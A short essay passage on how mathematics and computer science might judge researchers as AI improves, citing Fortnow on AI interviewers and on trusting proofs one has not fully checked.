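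In September 2026, *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) urged mathematics departments to state in that year's job advertisements which activities they expect to remain valuable as AI improves. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research and what part they played in it, though he suspects that computer science departments would be uneasy about leaving this to an AI.

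Mathematicians don't expect to fully understand everything they rely on. Fortnow writes in *Reading Messy Proofs* that he gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his own field, and that sometimes one has to trust the authors and other readers. An approver who uses such a result in an argument could reasonably trust them too, so a quiz should ask about the steps the approver personally vouches for. For the other steps, it is more useful to ask who has checked them.
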